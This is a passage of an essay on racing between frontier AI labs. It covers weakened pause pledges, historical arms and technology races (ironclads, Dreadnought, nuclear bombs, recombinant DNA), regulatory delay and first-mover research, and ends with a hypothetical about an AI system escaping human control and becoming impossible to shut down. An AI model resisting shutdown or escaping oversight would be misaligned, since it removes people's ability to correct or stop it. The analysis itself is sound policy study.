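Government attention seems to depend more on being first. OpenAI had rated a model High for hacking in February, but CSIS traces the executive order to Mythos. Anthropic announced a new ability and refused to sell it, which would have been less striking if a rival already had the ability. A second-place lab could have published the same safety framework, but its warning about hacking would not have been new.

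### Weaker promises can spread too

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own. The Future of Life Institute reported that by June 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies had cited competitors' behaviour.

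The timing does not prove that the other companies copied Anthropic. OpenAI added its provision about careless rivals in 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, and all four companies face similar competition. But a lab can drop a promise immediately without spending anything, while matching a rival's safeguards takes money and engineers, so if companies imitate one another, weaker promises should spread faster than stronger protections.

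The leading labs' public calls for restraint also depend on other companies stopping, and none of the labs offered to go first. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause.

Williams and Freund point out that under its new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and adds to it when rivals do or when it clearly leads, instead of starting high and making exceptions. A more careful rival could therefore lead Anthropic to add protections. But if every lab adopted the same rule and none had a clear lead, each could wait indefinitely for another to add them first.

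## What earlier technology races show

The AI race is still going on, so nobody can judge from its outcome whether a careful leader made the world safer. Older technology races have ended, so we can ask what each leader had to decide that others did not, how long its lead lasted, and whether following worked. The cases here are few and well known, and governments ran most of them, so they are weak evidence of how often leading or following is the better choice, but better evidence of what makes following safe.

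### Ironclads: the Royal Navy waits

In the 1850s Britain had the world's largest navy and little reason to want better warships, because a new type of ship could make its fleet obsolete and let a rival compete on equal terms. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was in charge of the navy's ship design, set out the policy in a memorandum of June 1858. He thought Britain should not introduce costly new kinds of warship "until such a course is forced upon her" by foreign navies. Once a rival had built something formidable, however, Britain had to match it.

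France had already ordered the first three ships of the La Gloire class in March 1858. La Gloire was the first seagoing ironclad and had a wooden hull covered with iron plates. Britain ordered HMS Warrior in May 1859. Warrior was bigger and faster, and had an iron hull, which could bear the weight of armour better than a wooden one. La Gloire was ready in August 1860 and Warrior in October 1861.

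The naval historian Andrew Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, argues that Britain deliberately let France go first with ironclads. By March 1858 the navy had its own design for a wooden-hulled ironclad, but it did not want to start an arms race. Britain had a far larger shipbuilding industry and expected to outbuild France if necessary. It also fortified its dockyards, which the French ships were meant to attack.

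France's lead lasted little more than a year and gained France almost nothing. Napoleon III had hoped that a modern fleet would pressure Britain into supporting his plans to change Europe's borders, but Britain kept its freedom to act. In December 1861 the French government gave up its power to raise extra money without consulting parliament, which Lambert treats as the effective end of the race. France did not finish the ironclads it ordered in 1860 until 1865–67.

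Britain's position as the follower looked less comfortable at the time. Howard Fuller writes in *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country* that the naval members of the Admiralty's board warned in early 1861 that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862. They counted six French ironclads launched or nearly complete and ten more on order. Fuller thinks the alarm was sincere, but Lambert argues that the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, never saw the ironclads as a serious threat and used the public's fear to raise money for defence. Both may be right, since the admirals could have been frightened while Palmerston was not.

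Britain's response also went less smoothly than Walker's policy implied. Warrior's bow and stern had no armour, and Palmerston called her "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". The navy's own yards were full of wooden ships, and private builders ran late and over budget. Warrior cost about £42 a ton instead of the estimated £31.50. In May 1861 Walker's successor proposed turning half-built wooden battleships into ironclads, which saved time and money.

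Palmerston also understood that a follower needs to build quickly. In 1861, Parliament discussed a treaty that would let Britain have twice as many ironclads as France. Palmerston imagined the French emperor agreeing, but refusing to sit with his "hands crossed" until Britain had built them.

Shipbuilding capacity made Walker's policy safe. Britain could replace an obsolete fleet faster than France could exploit a new one. It also usually had time to respond, because an ironclad took years to build and was hard to hide. A country with fewer shipyards could have followed the same policy and stayed behind for good. The simple race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman leaves out this possibility because it fixes each team's capability in advance.

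### HMS Dreadnought: the Royal Navy goes first

Half a century later, the same navy did the opposite. Britain began building HMS Dreadnought in October 1905 and sent her to sea for trials a year later. She had ten 12-inch guns, while most battleships had four, and she was the first battleship with steam turbines, which made her faster than her rivals. She was so much stronger than older battleships that people began to call them "pre-dreadnoughts".

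Admiral Sir John Fisher, who led the navy, had good reason to think that others were about to build such a ship. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had described one in print in 1903. In May 1905 Japan had started a battleship that was meant to carry only heavy guns, though Japan could not get enough of them, and the United States was planning two. Waiting could have preserved Britain's advantage in older ships, but probably not for long.

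Germany started its first comparable ship, Nassau, only in the summer of 1907, and it entered service in October 1909, nearly three years after Dreadnought. Critics complained that Fisher had thrown away Britain's huge superiority in older battleships, because Germany now had to match only the new ones. Britain stayed ahead by outbuilding Germany again. After a public scare in 1909, the government ordered eight large warships in a single year.

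Britain's industry therefore protected the country both when it followed and when it led. Fisher alone decided to go first, but his decision probably brought the new type of battleship forward by only a few years. Both sides spent those years building more dreadnoughts, and Britain did not use the time to be more cautious.

### The atomic bomb and the four-year monopoly

Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in 1944, hoped an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left.

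The Manhattan Project was started to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had given up, but hardly anyone else did. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled his colleagues' reasons for staying. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over before taking a moral stand, and some feared for their careers. An AI lab that says it must lead because careless competitors are close behind could also keep racing after they fall back, unless it decides in advance what it would do in that case.

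By the summer of 1945 the United States had to decide whether to use the atomic bomb, whether to warn Japan or demonstrate the weapon first, and what to tell its allies. No other country could make these decisions. On 11 June, five weeks before the first test, seven scientists at the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory gave their advice in the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck. They included Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020), they urged the government not to use the bomb against Japan and favoured showing it to the world in an uninhabited place, then seeking international control.

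In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) also based their argument on the length of America's lead. They expected a nuclear arms race to begin the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and thought other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start. If a race was inevitable, they wanted to delay it "as long as possible in order to increase our headstart still further" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). Their case for restraint did not depend entirely on other countries' goodwill, because they thought that keeping the bomb secret for longer would also help the United States stay ahead.

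A panel of senior scientists advising the government disagreed, concluding that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, killing more than 100,000 people.

This is the clearest historical case for premises 1 and 2. Only one country could make the decision, no rival could have made it for another four years, and nobody could reverse its effects. It also shows that the decision won't necessarily be careful even when both premises hold. The leader had conflicting expert advice and very little time, and was still fighting a war.

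America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. According to the physicist Herbert York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), most American atomic scientists had predicted that it would last four or five years. Officials were still astonished, because many had forgotten the prediction or never heard it, and most thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward. Spies had helped the Soviet Union catch up, and its first bomb closely copied an American design.

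The United States had a far longer lead than any AI lab is likely to get, and it tried to use some of that time for safety. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and the United States kept building bombs in the meantime. American leaders also came to rely on their nuclear monopoly. York writes that many people saw it as compensation for the West's smaller armies, which made it harder to give up.

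One result of the monopoly does support premise 3. The United States never used the bomb again after Nagasaki, although for four years no enemy could have retaliated with its own. A more aggressive government might have used it. The benefit came from the leader's restraint, which is easy to overlook.

### The hydrogen bomb: could the leader have waited?

The Soviet atomic test in 1949 led some American scientists and politicians to demand a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". It would use an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to set off the fusion of light ones, and could be about 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. Its advocates thought the Soviet Union would eventually build one. They argued that if America did not, it would at best become a second-class power.

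On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, recommended against the crash programme. Its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had run Los Alamos during the war. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, although they thought it had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce one. They hoped America's example would set some limit on war. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought physical evidence would probably reveal a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspections.

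The committee did not rely on the Soviet Union to hold back. The majority argued that if the Soviet Union built the weapon and used it, America's large stock of atomic bombs would allow "comparably effective" reprisals. The committee wanted the country to have enough other weapons to give this one up safely, and it also recommended making more atomic bombs and developing smaller ones for the battlefield.

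The Atomic Energy Commission usually took responsibility for decisions about new weapons. This time its members wrote that they could not make the final decision themselves, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. President Truman ordered the programme to go ahead in January 1950.

Twenty-five years later York, who had worked on nuclear weapons, used the dates of the actual tests to ask what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. The United States set off its first true hydrogen bomb, a 10-megaton device called Mike, in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

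York assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. In both of his imagined histories, the United States starts a crash programme only after detecting the Soviet test of August 1953. By then it would have had better computers, several more years of theory and some results from smaller fusion experiments. York therefore thought the crash programme would have taken no longer than the real one, and perhaps less time.

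| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| Who is ahead | United States, by three years | United States, by roughly one to three years | Neither, by more than a few months |

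In the most probable alternative, the Soviet bomb comes later because the Mike test never happens. York thought Mike had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design was possible, and that its fallout might have given them clues to how the design worked. Going first may therefore have helped the Soviet Union catch up, as it can help rivals in AI.

Even the worst plausible case did not worry York. A country needs several years to turn one successful test into a large stock of weapons, so a few months' difference in test dates would have mattered less than the number of bombs each side could make. The United States could make more, and this industrial capacity made it possible to wait, as it had with the ironclads. The United States also had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, at least about as powerful as the Soviet bomb of August 1953.

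York put the chance that waiting would have prevented hydrogen bombs at well below even. At best, he thought, a delay might have lasted until both countries had leaders more interested in limiting weapons. But he argued that the chance was worth taking because waiting carried so little risk.

Soviet physicists later recalled that they got nothing useful from Mike's fallout, so the direct help that York suspected seems not to have existed. The evidence that such a bomb was possible could still have spurred them on. York's worst plausible case does not depend on whether the fallout helped, since in that case the Soviet Union already succeeds on the real date.

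Another Soviet physicist, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This counts against the hope that the Soviets would follow America's example, but York had not assumed they would. A harder objection to answer is that York was judging with hindsight. In January 1950 nobody knew how to build the weapon, and Truman could not have been confident that America would work out how in under three years if it started late.

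Oppenheimer dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb once a workable design appeared in 1951, largely because he thought a Soviet bomb was inevitable, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. This suggests that it is easier to hold back from a technology that may not work than from one that almost certainly will. A lab that wants the option of not developing a capability may need to decide before it knows how to build it.

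### Recombinant DNA: leaders who asked everyone to stop

In the early 1970s a few laboratories, most of them in California, learned how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when other scientists warned of the danger, but this could not stop other laboratories from doing similar experiments as the technique spread.

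In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, Berg and ten other researchers asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses linked to cancer. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the most practical method of doing this work, so the pause would set them back at least as much as anyone else.

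Berg later said that laboratories everywhere had complied with the pause. In February 1975, about 150 people at the Asilomar conference centre in California agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued similar rules as formal guidelines in 1976.

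The leading scientists could credibly call for the moratorium because other researchers knew they understood the work and had something to lose. But they did not need to stay ahead for long or pause alone. They used their position to get a common rule, which worked better than Berg's private decision could have. This supports Karnofsky's view that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose stopping.

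The circumstances were unusually favourable for a moratorium. The field was small, its members knew one another, and the same few public bodies paid for much of their work. Few people had money at stake yet. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

Cooperation became harder once several groups were racing to develop a product, human insulin made in bacteria. Because the guidelines treated natural human genes as hazardous, a Harvard group took its experiments to a high-security laboratory in England in 1978. Genentech and its partners largely avoided the restrictions by building the gene from chemicals, and they announced success that September. A safety rule can change who wins a race, and competitors will look for methods it does not cover.

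The feared accidents did not happen, and regulators later relaxed the rules. As with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, it is hard to tell whether the precautions worked or the danger was small. The pause at least caused little disruption, since it delayed some kinds of experiment for less than a year and the leading laboratories kept their lead.

### Medical devices: waiting for the rules

Going first can also be slow because nobody has decided what counts as safe. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2014) measured this delay for medical devices in the United States by comparing the first device of each new type with its first follower, using US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals between 1977 and 2007. The data covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

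The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process, which implies roughly 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. The final version of the study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), estimates that a delay of this length costs a company at least 7% of what it spends to bring a high-risk device to market.

The pioneers seem to have waited longer for approval mostly because neither they nor the FDA knew what evidence was enough. Approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, but they fell by about 40% for later devices once the FDA had published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how the agency would judge it.

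Earlier studies had found the opposite for drugs, where pioneers got through the process faster. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern pointed out that drugs are fairly similar to one another and that regulators had decades of practice with them. Going first is therefore more likely to slow approval where products differ and standards are unsettled, conditions that describe AI better than drugs.

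The delay also affected who went first. Companies with little money made up a 25 to 52% smaller share of pioneers than of followers. If AI regulation worked in the same way, the first lab to reach a capability threshold would lose several months working out the tests with the regulator, and its rivals would then benefit from the answers. This could erase a lead of a few months and so reduce the reward for racing. It would also penalise a careful leader for doing work that everyone needs, although published guidance shortens the wait.

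AI developers in the United States do not currently need this kind of approval to release a model, so the first lab to reach a threshold can decide for itself when it has tested enough.

### Consumer products: how often pioneers keep their lead

The decisions that fall to the first company in a market are usually about price and design, so these cases reveal little about safety. They do offer evidence on how long a lead lasts and whether a company can follow and still compete.

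For years, business researchers believed that the first company in a market usually won. Their databases suggested that pioneers held about 30% of their markets and that nearly half of them were market leaders. Golder and Tellis (1993) suspected in *Pioneer Advantage* that these figures were too high, because the databases left out companies that had failed and relied on companies to describe themselves. In one database, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers.

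Golder and Tellis went back to books and magazines published when each market they studied was new. In the 1960s, for example, the business press admired Howard Johnson's, a pioneer of restaurant franchising that had become the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. For 36 types of product, from cameras to disposable nappies, they identified the first company to sell the product and the "early leader", the company with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

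| | First company to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading when studied | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, but the average was five years in markets that began after the Second World War. In those newer markets the typical pioneer led for only five years. Golder and Tellis attributed the early leaders' success mainly to their willingness to spend heavily on building the market.

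The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pioneers. Golder and Tellis picked each pioneer for being first, regardless of how it later did, but counted a company as an early leader only if it had already beaten its rivals, so their table leaves out the many followers that entered late and failed. The study therefore shows that pioneers often lose their lead, but not that a typical follower does better than a typical pioneer. It also measured market share, not profit, so some pioneers may have made good money before they disappeared.

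Later research did not settle the question. The economist Marvin Lieberman, a longtime critic of work in this field, concludes that being first is better only "in some circumstances". He suggests that very large companies should probably aim to be fast followers, while a small start-up has little choice but to pioneer something, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. The article also describes research finding that pioneers do best when both the market and the technology change slowly. For example, European mobile phone companies that pioneered one generation of networks lost their advantage when the next arrived.

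Because AI changes very quickly, these findings suggest that a commercial lead will be fragile. They also somewhat support the view that a lab can survive a few months behind the frontier. But successful followers usually had plenty of money. Kellogg Insight's *The Second Mover Advantage* cites a study that put the cost of imitation at about two-thirds of the pioneer's development cost in industries such as chemicals and electronics.

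### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The table gives the time between the first example of each technology and the first rival that roughly matched it. Ships are dated from when they were ready for service.

| Technology | First | First close match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagoing ironclad | La Gloire, August 1860 | HMS Warrior, October 1861 | 14 months |
| All-big-gun battleship | HMS Dreadnought, December 1906 | Nassau, October 1909 | Nearly 3 years |
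| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years and 6 weeks |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| AI that completes AISI's 32-step attack | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 16 days |

The AI gap is measured from Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's public release, so it does not show how far apart the labs were in private. Even so, AI labs match one another much faster than these governments did. A follower therefore loses less by waiting, which strengthens the case for following.

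Being a few months behind could also do a follower more harm in AI than it did with hydrogen bombs. York could dismiss a gap of that length because one test did not give a country a usable arsenal. A lab that finishes a model can run many thousands of copies as soon as it has the chips, and somebody who steals the weights can copy them in hours. The gap could matter even more if the leading lab uses its model to help build a better one, which no navy could do with a battleship.

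Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI to a shipyard. If a lab had more chips and money than the leader, it could let the leader go first and then catch up, as Britain did with ironclads. Google, which makes its own AI chips, comes closest to that position.

Walker's policy also relied on Britain being able to see what France was building. Fermi and Rabi thought a pledge could work because a hydrogen bomb test is hard to hide, and the United States did detect the Soviet test of August 1953. Training an AI model releases no radioactive debris for rivals to detect. If a follower learns of a rival's internal model as late as outsiders learned of Anthropic's Model 2, it may be too late to respond.

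The number of rivals matters too. The main naval and nuclear races involved two countries that could watch and bargain with each other, or at least try to. The AI race involves many more developers, and any one of them that catches up can end a leader's restraint. The biologists of 1974 stopped many laboratories at once, but they did so before the work was worth billions, and most of those laboratories depended on public funding that could come with conditions. No funder has that power over the AI labs. A government could gain it by making permission to train or release a model depend on shared rules.

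The historical cases differ most in whether anyone could undo what the leader did. Britain could answer La Gloire with a better ship, and losing a year did it little harm, but nobody could undo the bombing of Hiroshima. Most AI releases so far have been closer to La Gloire, because defenders can repair much of the damage. But if a lab published the weights of a dangerous model, or lost control of an AI system that people could not shut down, a follower could do nothing about it afterwards, however many chips it had.
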